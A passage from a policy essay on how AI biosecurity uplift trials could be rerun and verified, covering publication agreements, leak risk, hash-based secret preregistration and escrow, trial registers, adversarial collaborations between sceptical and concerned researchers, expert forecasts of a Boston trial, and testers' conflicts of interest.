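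The details of an alarming result can be hazardous, and even reporting that a named model helps novices a great deal could attract malicious users. The Forum suggests that researchers might share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Such a delay makes sense for details, but developers replace their models within months, so a risk ratio published a year late would mostly concern a model that few people still used.

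A government institute may not be free to publish either. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

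Money is also an obstacle. The centre receives $10 million a year, so another trial costing $1.9 million, as Boston's did, would use almost a fifth of its budget. The 640-person trial discussed in the previous section would take at least a third. AISI's budget is about eight times as large, so it is the more realistic host for a rerun.

Private evaluators have even less protection. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to word an unwelcome result gently, even if the current contract allows publication.

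A partial solution is to agree, before the rerun starts, on what a short public statement will include. It could give the number of people in each arm, the number who succeeded, the risk ratio with its interval, and whether the two trials agreed according to a criterion chosen in advance. None of this would help an attacker make anything. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose that government institutes maintain secure registries of evaluation results. If such a registry recorded every rerun at its start and published the total number, outsiders in the example would know that three of the ten results were missing.

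### Terms for a workable agreement

Most of these problems have a contractual remedy. A model agreement for reruns might contain the following terms. The time limits are only suggestions.

- The agreement names uplift trials explicitly and lets supervised members of the public use the model with its filters off.
- An annex lists every document and the roles that may see it. The contractor and its staff sign the same secrecy terms as the institute.
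- The developer keeps the exact model version available until the rerun and any regrading are over. It doesn't read the AI arm's conversations before the results are final, except in an emergency.
- The institute owns the new records, keeps them for five years and may show them to another team that accepts the same terms.
- The consent form tells participants which kinds of organisations may see their data and until when they can withdraw it.
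- The institute publishes the agreed statement within 90 days of the final analysis. The developer may ask for more time to strengthen its safeguards and may object to hazardous details, but it can't remove the result. An adviser whom both sides chose beforehand settles disputes.
- Each party pays for losses that its own breach causes, up to a fixed limit.
- Neither side may end the agreement because it dislikes the result.

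Developers will probably resist the publication term most. An institute could make it easier to accept by offering the same term to every developer, so that no company alone risks bad news. This might still not persuade a developer that has never published a trial.

Some agreements will also need a term covering secret protocols held in escrow, so that neither side can change the plan unnoticed once results start to come in.

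### Does sharing make a leak more likely?

Every additional person who sees a secret document could lose it, sell it or fall for a phishing email. If each of N people independently has a probability q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Suppose q is 0.1% and 20 people at the developer have the full protocol. The chance of a leak is then about 2.0%. If the institute and the contractor add another 30 people, the chance more than doubles, to about 4.9%. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the possibility that a single intrusion into a shared server could expose everything at once, but the example still shows that the objection is sound.

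Whether the extra 2.9 percentage points are worth accepting depends on what the rerun could achieve. Leaving its price aside, the rerun is worthwhile if

c × H > 0.029 × L,

where c is the chance that it corrects a wrong decision about the model, H is the harm from leaving that decision uncorrected and L is the harm from a leak. If the two harms are equally large, c has to exceed about 3%.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first trial missed a dangerous amount of uplift, and a 50% chance that the developer would act on a contrary result. If a rerun has the Boston trial's 36% power, the chance that it detects missed uplift and leads the developer to act is c = 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 3.6%, which barely justifies the risk. With 80% power, c is 8%. An institute that can't afford a large enough rerun should therefore hesitate to ask for the secrets.

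The harm from a leak depends heavily on which document gets out. A list of ordinary cloning tasks would give an attacker little information that isn't in a textbook. Full threat models, scoring rules for attack plans and transcripts from an unfiltered model are much more dangerous. A laboratory can rerun the study exactly without the old transcripts. If the contractor gets only the tasks, most of the 30 additional people never see the most dangerous material.

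Participants are the largest group to see confidential material, and agreements between organisations do little to restrain them. Another trial the size of the Boston one would show the tasks to about 150 more people, half of whom would also spend weeks talking to a model without filters. The team can keep participants' devices in the laboratory and have them sign secrecy terms, but they will still remember what they learned. This is a good reason to use harmless stand-in tasks, however strong the contracts are.

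A developer that fears a leak could start by letting a few of the institute's staff reanalyze the records on the developer's premises, without taking copies away. If they find that a coding mistake explains the result, the developer may never have to send the protocol to a contractor.

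## Secret preregistration and protocols held in escrow

A second team with access to a developer's records still has to check whether the analysis plan on file is the one the developer had before it saw the results. In open science, researchers make this possible by preregistering their plan in a public, dated record. A developer that can't publish its plan can still prove later that it fixed the plan in advance, either by publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the plan's text) or by depositing the plan beforehand with someone both sides trust.

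### Committing to a plan with a hash

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to construct two files that produce the same string. A team can use the function in four steps.

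1. The team writes its plan, m, with the tasks, endpoint, pass marks, sample size and statistical test, and saves a final copy.
2. A computer generates a random string, r, of a fixed length such as 64 characters, and the team puts it in front of the plan.
3. The team calculates c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". It publishes c somewhere it can't backdate, such as a public registry.
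4. After the trial, the team shows r and m to a checker, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with c.

If the checker's hash of the plan matches the one the team published, the plan existed when the team published that hash. The checker can be a government institute that has signed a confidentiality agreement, so the plan never has to become public.

The random string stops people from guessing the protocol. Suppose a team hashed only a one-line statement of its endpoint, sample size and statistical test. With 50 plausible endpoints, 300 sample sizes and four tests, there are 60,000 possible statements. An ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches the team's hash. A long protocol is harder to guess, but the plan for an exact rerun may differ from the original only in its dates and the name of the model. Anyone who had the original could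 try a few names and learn which unreleased model the team was testing. With the random string in front of the protocol, they would also have to guess its 64 characters, which is infeasible.

The team has to keep the string and the exact file, because even re-saving a document can change its hash. The team can also hash the laboratory tasks and the statistical plan separately, each with its own random string. It could then show everyone the endpoint and pass marks, but show the tasks only to the institute.

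A hash gives the latest date at which the team could have written the plan, but it doesn't show that the trial hadn't already started. A secret trial could address this by using public random numbers, as the Boston trial did. Hong and colleagues based that trial's assignment on numbers from the Randomness Beacon, a service of the US standards agency NIST that publishes fresh numbers at regular intervals, so nobody could have known them earlier. If a team published its plan's hash and then based the assignment on numbers the beacon had yet to publish, the plan would have to be older than the assignment. The team would also need to commit to the list of participants and its order beforehand. Otherwise, it could finish the trial first and then reorder the list so that the arms matched the numbers.

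### Registries and escrow agents

Economists already have a registry for randomized trials, run by the American Economic Association (AEA), that accepts partly secret entries. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs*, researchers can hide some fields until the trial is complete and upload confidential documents, which the registry never shares without their permission. J-PAL's *Trial registration*, a guide from a research network that runs trials on poverty, says the registry time-stamps each submission and every later change.

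Readers can look up the history of a registry entry. In one entry, a team replaced its plan 27 minutes after the previous version, adding "no track changes, sorry for that" to the title. In another, the plan became public when the trial's status changed to completed. In a third, the plan became public in December 2025, and the history gives two hashes of the file, but it doesn't establish that anyone could see them while the plan was private. The file name includes "December 2025", and the previous published version of the entry is almost two years older, so the plan may be much newer than the registration. The hashes come from MD5 and SHA-1, two old functions. For each function, cryptographers have made pairs of different files with the same hash, so a developer should use a newer function.

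An escrow agent is a third party that holds the plan and releases it only under agreed conditions. Nobody can tell from a hash alone whether the original document was a full protocol or a blank page, but a scientist working for the agent could read the plan and check that it contains everything a second team would need. The agent could also hand the plan over if the developer had lost its own copy or no longer wanted to cooperate.

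| Method | Who can read the plan before release | What outsiders can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The team | Whether a plan shown later is the one the team committed to | The team loses the file or the random string, or hashed an incomplete plan |
| Private registry entry | The team and possibly registry staff | Dates of the entry and of later changes | The team never releases the plan |
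| Escrow agent | The team and the agent | The agent's statement about the date and content | The agent leaks the plan or lets the team replace it |

Using a hash and an agent together removes some of these weaknesses. If the team publishes the hash on the day it deposits the plan, the agent can't secretly accept a replacement. A leak is still possible, but the agent can encrypt the plan after checking it and split the key between two organisations so that neither can open the file alone.

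### The changes in the Boston trial

Active Site registered its protocol on AsPredicted, a site that records research plans, before participants began. It registered its statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the team learned who had been in which arm. Both plans are now online, so readers can compare them with the published paper. The table lists the main changes.

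| Change | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A looser standard for moving on from the pipetting task | Day 2 | Few participants were passing |
| Minimum DNA yield in cloning cut to a fifth | Before the first sample | The supplies couldn't produce the original amount |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test | Before unblinding | Too few successes for a z-test |
| Pass mark for virus production cut to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received too little material |

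The change to the cloning yield is easy to accept because nobody had submitted a sample yet. The cut in the pass mark for virus production needs more scrutiny because the trial was over and the task was part of the main endpoint. Hong and colleagues sensibly set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve. They didn't know which arm each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour one arm. A new mark can still shift the risk ratio by chance, but a reader who knows the original mark can ask for the result under both.

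Readers have to trust the team's account that only the two staff members who collected the samples knew the arm assignments, because the registered dates don't prove that the team was blind. In a secret trial, an escrow agent could make blinding easier to check by holding the assignment list until the team had deposited its final plan.

If the Boston record had been secret, readers would have seen only the final pass mark and had no reason to ask about an earlier one. The team could preserve some of this history with a chain of hashes. Each new commitment would include the previous hash, c₂ = H(r₂ ‖ c₁ ‖ m₂), so that the team couldn't later remove a version from the middle. Outsiders would see that the plan had changed after the trial ended, but not whether the team had corrected a typing error or cut a pass mark to a fifth of its original value. They would learn much more from a short public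 label on each change, such as "pass mark, arms unknown", which would give an attacker nothing useful.

### What preregistration achieves

A registered plan does little good unless someone compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for outcome switching, in which researchers drop planned outcomes or add new ones without disclosing it. Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, as the Boston paper does.

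The trial papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes. They left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, but this has little force because the project accepted any change that the authors disclosed. Their objection that registry entries are often vague or out of date is stronger. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. They also counted a trial as misreported even if the discrepancy was minor, without judging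 whether it would mislead doctors, so 87% is not the share of trials with wrong conclusions. They acknowledged two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, even with public documents. Outsiders could not check a secret trial, so the escrow agent or the institute would have to do it.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether results changed once registration became normal. They reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome,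 so the researchers might have presented those trials as successes if they had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize.

This is suggestive, but the comparison can't separate registration from other changes around 2000, such as better standard care or fewer promising new drugs. All the later trials and none of the earlier ones were in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Kaplan and Irvin did check whether later trials more often compared the treatment with another active drug, and found little change. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them can't have registered there before they began.

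In psychology, registered reports can be compared with ordinary papers from the same period. Before researchers collect any data for a registered report, a journal reviews their plan and promises to publish the study (*Practical routes to preregistration*). Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

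Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. But researchers chose whether to use registered reports, and they may have chosen them for riskier ideas or for replications of doubtful findings. *Preregistration in practice* notes that the comparison didn't cover effect sizes. It also cites two studies with much smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, in which the registered group included ordinary preregistered papers. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found relatively little evidence on whether registered reports work as intended, and set out to compare them with closely matched standard papers.

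Research on extrasensory perception provides an unusual test of registered reports, because most scientists think there is no effect to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers that include such research, found that 8.4% of tests in early registered reports were significant (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in the other papers. The first figure is compatible with chance and the second is far above it, although not every test concerned whether such powers exist.

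All these comparisons come from fields where researchers usually hope for a positive result, whereas a developer may prefer an uplift trial to find no effect. A fixed plan also prevents a team from choosing the endpoint with the lowest ratio, but these studies provide no direct evidence of how well this works. Secret preregistration also lacks the journal's promise to publish. The publication term suggested in the previous section could replace that promise, especially if an institute also reviewed the plan in advance.

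### The trials that stay hidden

A hash shows that a plan existed when the hash was published, but not that it was the only plan. A team could publish hashes of ten plans for one trial, each with a different endpoint, and later reveal only the plan that suited it. It could also run several trials and disclose one. In either case, the disclosed plan would still match its hash.

Suppose a model doubles novices' chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial the size of Boston's would still have about a 10% chance of finding a ratio of 1 or less. If a developer ran five such trials, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Anyone who saw only that trial would be badly misled, even if it was flawless and its plan was fully preregistered.

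Economists can now begin to count unreported results because their trials are in a registry. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026), a conference presentation, describes a project to measure what fraction of the hypotheses registered with the AEA have available results after eight or nine years. The project also includes an experiment on what keeps authors from reporting the rest.

A register of uplift trials could record that each trial exists without describing what it tests. An entry might contain a serial number, the hash of the plan, the planned start and end dates, whether the trial involves laboratory work, and its current status. The register would allow one plan per trial, with amendments chained to it, so a team couldn't register ten plans with different endpoints and choose among them later. Competitors might infer from even a bare entry that a new model was coming, so the operator could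 leave out the developer's name for the first six months.

Because the register would hold no protocols, its operator wouldn't need security clearances, and a university or an existing registry could run it. The Frontier Model Forum knows the companies well, but it is less independent because they are its members and it helped fund the Boston trial. A government institute could hold the full protocols in escrow separately. The US centre has recently been silent about its research, so the public register is probably safer with another organisation.

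Developers would also need a reason to register every trial, including those whose results they might not want to disclose. AEA journals require field experiments to be registered before submission, but that rule doesn't affect a developer that never submits its trials to a journal. Ethics boards may have more influence. Advarra, the board that oversaw the Boston trial, approved the protocol and all its amendments. If boards asked for a register number before approving a trial, a developer would find it much harder to leave one out. Contractors could also file a short notice of each trial they ran, which the operator could check against the register. A small trial on a company's own staff, with no outside board or contractor, might still go unregistered.

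### When the agent releases a protocol

In the economists' registry, release depends on the researchers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*, a guide for the organisation's staff, explains that when a trial reaches its end date, the system emails the investigators and asks them to publish the hidden fields. They can ignore the email. An escrow agreement for uplift trials should therefore contain the developer's consent from the start, so that the agent can act without asking again. Any of these events could trigger release to a qualified team that has signed the confidentiality terms:

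- The developer cites the trial in a system card or uses it to justify weaker safeguards.
- The developer releases the model that the trial tested.
- Twelve months pass after the planned end date, whether or not the developer has finished the trial.
- The developer closes, or stops answering the agent's requests.

The third trigger matters for abandoned trials, because without it a developer could keep a protocol secret forever by never declaring the trial complete. A developer with a good reason for delay, such as a laboratory accident, could ask the agent for a fixed extension, and the extension would appear in the register. If the developer thinks part of the protocol has become too dangerous to share even with a cleared team, the adviser named in the agreement would decide whether to share it.

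The escrow agent should release every version of the protocol with its date, so that the second team can grade its own samples under both the old and the new pass marks.

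## Joint designs by teams that disagree about the risk

Putting a plan in escrow stops a team from changing its endpoint once the results are in, but people who accept the endpoint can still disagree about what the results mean. After the Boston trial, researchers who agreed on the main numbers drew quite different conclusions about the risk. If researchers who disagree design the next trial together, they can decide beforehand which results would count against each side's view.

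### The sceptical and concerned positions

Sceptics think attackers mostly lack things a chatbot can't supply, such as hands-on skill, materials and a working organisation. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera accepts that AI helps with research and planning. But most of the later steps are physical, and all of them have to succeed. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be less than 1%, so an attacker who got help with a few steps would probably still fail.

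The same arithmetic can also be a reason to worry. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would go from 0.8% to 2.8%. Nearly every attacker would still fail, but 3.6 times as many would succeed. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody tries again, and neither assumption seems to have held in Boston.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship rather than reading. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, also stresses organisation and management. According to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, which covers her 2014 book, living organisms behave unpredictably, so weapons programmes depend on specialised knowledge and have rarely achieved their goals, however much they spent.

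The concerned camp considers the 2025 result a poor guide to how much AI could help an attacker. In their essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that novices need days to learn manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it, and weeks to months to run a whole protocol. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

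They support this with the number of people who learn such skills, including the 131,500 Americans who received biology degrees in 2022. This is fairly weak evidence, because those students had teachers, and Olvera's point is that a lone attacker has none.

Others in this camp blame the models, the way participants used them, or the choice of participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong choices of materials or method may explain more of the cloning failures than clumsy handwork does. Luca Righetti suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, expects people with advanced biology degrees to benefit more, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

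Two past cases give some support to Nelson's concern about trained people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with science degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. But novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small benefit to each novice could matter more in total.

### How each camp read the Boston result

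Olvera cites the trial as evidence that AI helped with individual tasks but did not meaningfully improve completion of the whole sequence. She adds that the tasks covered only a fraction of what a weapon requires. Concerned researchers point to the same gap but expect better models or better-trained users to close it.

Even the trial's two senior authors emphasise different things. Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Righetti said nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus at all, though he also wrote in his post for METR that the trial suggested a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

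Both camps can also cite the finding that the models often gave bad advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong, which would remain a problem as long as models make mistakes. Torres notes that newer models seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong answers. The two camps therefore disagree partly about whether good enough advice would get a novice through the laboratory work. The Boston trial couldn't test that because the models' advice was often poor.

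### How an adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method after years of unproductive exchanges with critics. In a 2001 study, Barbara Mellers arbitrated between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about when people make a particular error in judging probabilities. Their procedure has roughly five steps.

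1. The two sides agree on a question that an experiment could answer.
2. Each side writes down what it expects, which result would change its mind at least somewhat, and how it would explain a result it didn't expect.
3. Both sides approve the participants, measures and analysis before anyone collects data.
4. A neutral arbiter keeps the predictions, controls the data and settles disputes during the study.
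5. Everyone publishes the results together, and each side adds its own interpretation. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish without it.

Kahneman, Mellers and Hertwig also advised both sides to expect an inconclusive first study and to let each side propose a follow-up. Kahneman and Hertwig still partly disagreed after several experiments.

The method works with more than two positions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 6,181 people that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and willingness to update beliefs. Biologists could likewise include a team that accepts the null result for novices but expects AI to help experts.

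### What happened when opponents worked together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31.

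During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

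One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, in AI systems by 2030. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. But sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said they would respond to real demonstrations, which is encouraging for uplift trials. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the method's limits.

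The Cogitate Consortium ran a joint experiment on two theories of consciousness and published it in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of integrated information theory expected sustained synchrony at the back of the brain while a person saw an image. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory expected a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared. Researchers who were neutral between the theories recorded the brain activity of 256 people. They didn't find the sustained synchrony and mostly didn't find the burst, although some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

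Leading supporters did not give up their theories, and the dispute spread beyond the experiment's participants. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium presented its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's core. A joint uplift trial therefore needs predictions that members of each camp who are not running the trial also accept as following from their position.

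### Forecasts of the Boston trial

Before the Boston results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

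| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The virologists' error came mainly from expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that people who do this work know how hard it is for beginners, although the virologists also expected AI to add the least in relative terms.

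The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. If the true success rate in the AI arm had been 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Bad luck could explain the miss in the control arm, where the forecast rate of 12% would have produced five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. The forecasters may still have been right about how much AI multiplies the chances of success, because their ratio of about 2.3 is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

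Without recorded forecasts, a sceptic could claim afterwards to have expected the null result, and a concerned researcher could claim never to have expected much from 2025 models. Forecasts also show whether experts take a trial seriously as evidence. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

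Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how the results of a future trial would change their risk estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. But the median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was only 7% in a 2026 rerun with newer models and 11% in a 2030 rerun. Opinions were closer together in the second survey, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the results may not fully explain the change.

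An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about benchmark performance and other AI abilities. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the larger increase doesn't show that experts trust benchmarks more than laboratory trials.

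Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later that year. People who registered forecasts for 2026 can't easily claim afterwards that they expected something else.

### A joint uplift trial

The table shows a possible compromise on the main design choices. The demands listed for each camp are inferences from its published arguments, since nobody has yet negotiated such a trial.

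| Choice | Sceptical team's likely demand | Concerned team's likely demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices who work alone | People with some biology or strong AI skills | Novices for the main test; biology graduates in a separate, smaller trial |
| Duration | A deadline fixed in advance | Enough time to learn from failures | 16 weeks, twice as long as in Boston |
| Training | No biology lessons disguised as AI training | Practice with images and follow-up questions | Everyone passes a test of AI use on unrelated tasks before random assignment |
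| Filters | A conclusion that doesn't ignore safeguards | The best current model with filters off | Filters off, and the report says that it measures unfiltered access |
| Tasks | One continuous project | Basic skills only | Harmless tasks in which each participant's product is needed for the next stage |

If the AI arm does no better than an internet-only arm, that comparison wouldn't show whether the model gave bad advice or the novices lacked practical skill. A third arm could therefore have the internet plus complete, expert-checked written instructions for the same harmless tasks. If novices with correct instructions still fail, the concerned team can't attribute the null result to the model's mistakes. If they succeed much more often than the internet-only arm but the AI arm doesn't, better models may well help later. A model could also help more than the instructions do, because it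 can answer questions and look at photographs.

The teams would then agree on which results count against whom. Each ratio compares full completion with the internet-only arm.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval for AI is above 1 | The sceptical view that AI advice can't get novices through the laboratory work |
| The whole interval for AI is below 2 | The concerned view that current models help novices substantially |
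| The whole interval for written instructions is above 1 | The sceptical view that novices lack skill and not information |
| The whole interval for written instructions is below 2 | The concerned view that better advice would remove most of the barrier |

If the interval for AI lies entirely between 1 and 2, AI helps but doesn't double success, and each side was partly wrong. If the interval includes both 1 and 2, neither side may claim that the result supports it.

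The trial must also give both sides a fair chance. At Boston's success rate without AI, 320 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, but only about a 64% chance of ruling one out if AI has no effect. Sceptics could reasonably object to this imbalance, and correcting it would take the 460 people per arm calculated earlier.

A longer trial might reduce these numbers. If 16 weeks raised the success rate without AI to 20%, about 130 people per arm, or 390 across the three arms, would give an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling and a 92% chance of detecting one. Scaling the Boston trial's cost by participants and weeks gives a budget of roughly $4 million to $10 million, depending on how much of the original cost was fixed. The 20% is a guess, so the teams should first run a pilot under the control arm's conditions.

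The separate trial of biology graduates matters for policy but wouldn't help much to decide between the camps, because both positions imply that trained people would gain more. Concerned researchers expect this because trained people ask better questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies it because trained people can recognise bad advice.

### Can a camp always explain away the result?

A sceptic can respond to clear uplift by saying that the study used a harmless virus and real pathogens are harder to work with, and a concerned researcher can respond to a null result by saying that the next model may give a different one. Both may be right. Kahneman said late in life that adversaries rarely change their minds, so a joint study's success shouldn't be measured by whether they do.

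The second step of the procedure makes such replies harder to defend. If the sceptics accept before the trial that the harmless tasks are a fair test of laboratory skill, they can't easily reject the tasks afterwards. A new objection might still be valid, but readers will see that it is new, and the follow-up study can test it.

The teams can also write down how likely each result would be under each view. For simplicity, suppose AI either has no effect or doubles success. In the 390-person trial, the chance of an interval entirely above 1 would be about 92% if AI doubles success and 2.5% if it has no effect, making that result about 37 times as likely under the first view. After seeing such an interval, a sceptic who had given a doubling a 10% chance should raise that to about 80%. Someone who accepts those likelihoods but stays at 10% should explain why.

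By the same method, the actual Boston result is only a little more than twice as likely if AI had no effect as if it nearly doubled success. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the study should still give a near-doubling about a 31% chance after seeing the result. Both camps could therefore reasonably keep much of what they believed about uplift.

### Who speaks for each side?

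The Forecasting Research Institute's project shows how the choice of participants can affect a debate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the experts who formed the concerned group. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The groups differed in expertise as well as opinion, so other concerned or sceptical people might have behaved differently.

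Organisers of a confidential uplift trial have fewer people to choose from. Few biologists have security clearances, and those who do may have spent their careers studying threats, which could make sceptics harder to find. Overlap between teams narrows the choice further. For example, Nelly Mak, one of the researchers behind the reanalysis, also co-wrote SecureBio's essay on tacit knowledge.

Most of the negotiation doesn't require secret material. A dozen people from each camp could agree on the question, the predictions and the table of results using a public description of the tasks. Each camp would then choose one or two delegates to inspect the confidential version and check that it matches the description. Neither camp should be able to veto the other's delegates, because it could keep rejecting them until it got a weak opponent. If a camp has nobody with clearance, the sponsor can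 pay for someone from that camp to apply, or the teams can use only unclassified tasks.

Forecasts can help check whether each delegate is representative of their camp. Everyone in the camp would predict the trial's result before the delegates see anything secret. If most sceptics expect a ratio between 0.9 and 1.3 but their delegate expects 2.5, the camp should probably send someone else. The delegates should also be people their colleagues respect, because participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would strongly affect their own views.

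## Conflicts of interest when competitors check one another

A joint trial can be biased by its designers' opinions and by the financial interests of the organisations that run it. A developer that reruns a rival's uplift trial is checking a competing product, and it knows the rival may check its product next. Contractors, government institutes and funders also stand to gain or lose from the result.

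### What each party stands to gain

| Party | Possible gain from a high uplift figure | Possible gain from a low one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the tested model | A reputation for powerful models; support for rules that would burden others more | A quicker release with cheaper safeguards |
| Rival developer that runs the check | Delay or extra restrictions for a competitor | Gentle treatment when its own model's turn comes |
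| Contractor | A follow-up trial, since alarming results call for more study | Another contract from a satisfied client |
| Government institute | A case for a bigger budget or stronger powers | Continued access to models that developers share voluntarily |
| Funder | Attention to a danger it exists to reduce | Fewer restrictions on its members, if it is an industry body |

The same organisation often has reasons to want a high uplift figure and reasons to want a low one, so knowing who ran a trial doesn't reveal which way any bias went. The developer of the tested model usually has the clearest interest, which is in a low figure. But a company that already pays for expensive safeguards could gain from a high figure if lawmakers responded by requiring the same safeguards of every company, including those that let anyone download their models.

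In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) argues that mandatory cross-testing would raise the fixed cost of releasing a model, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. Two dominant companies that certified each other could keep competitors out without making anyone much safer.

A tester can favour one result without falsifying anything, by making design choices that a competent scientist could defend. To get a low uplift figure, it can recruit too few people, give them too little training in using the AI, or choose tasks that almost everyone fails. To get a high one, it can test the stage of the work where written advice helps most.

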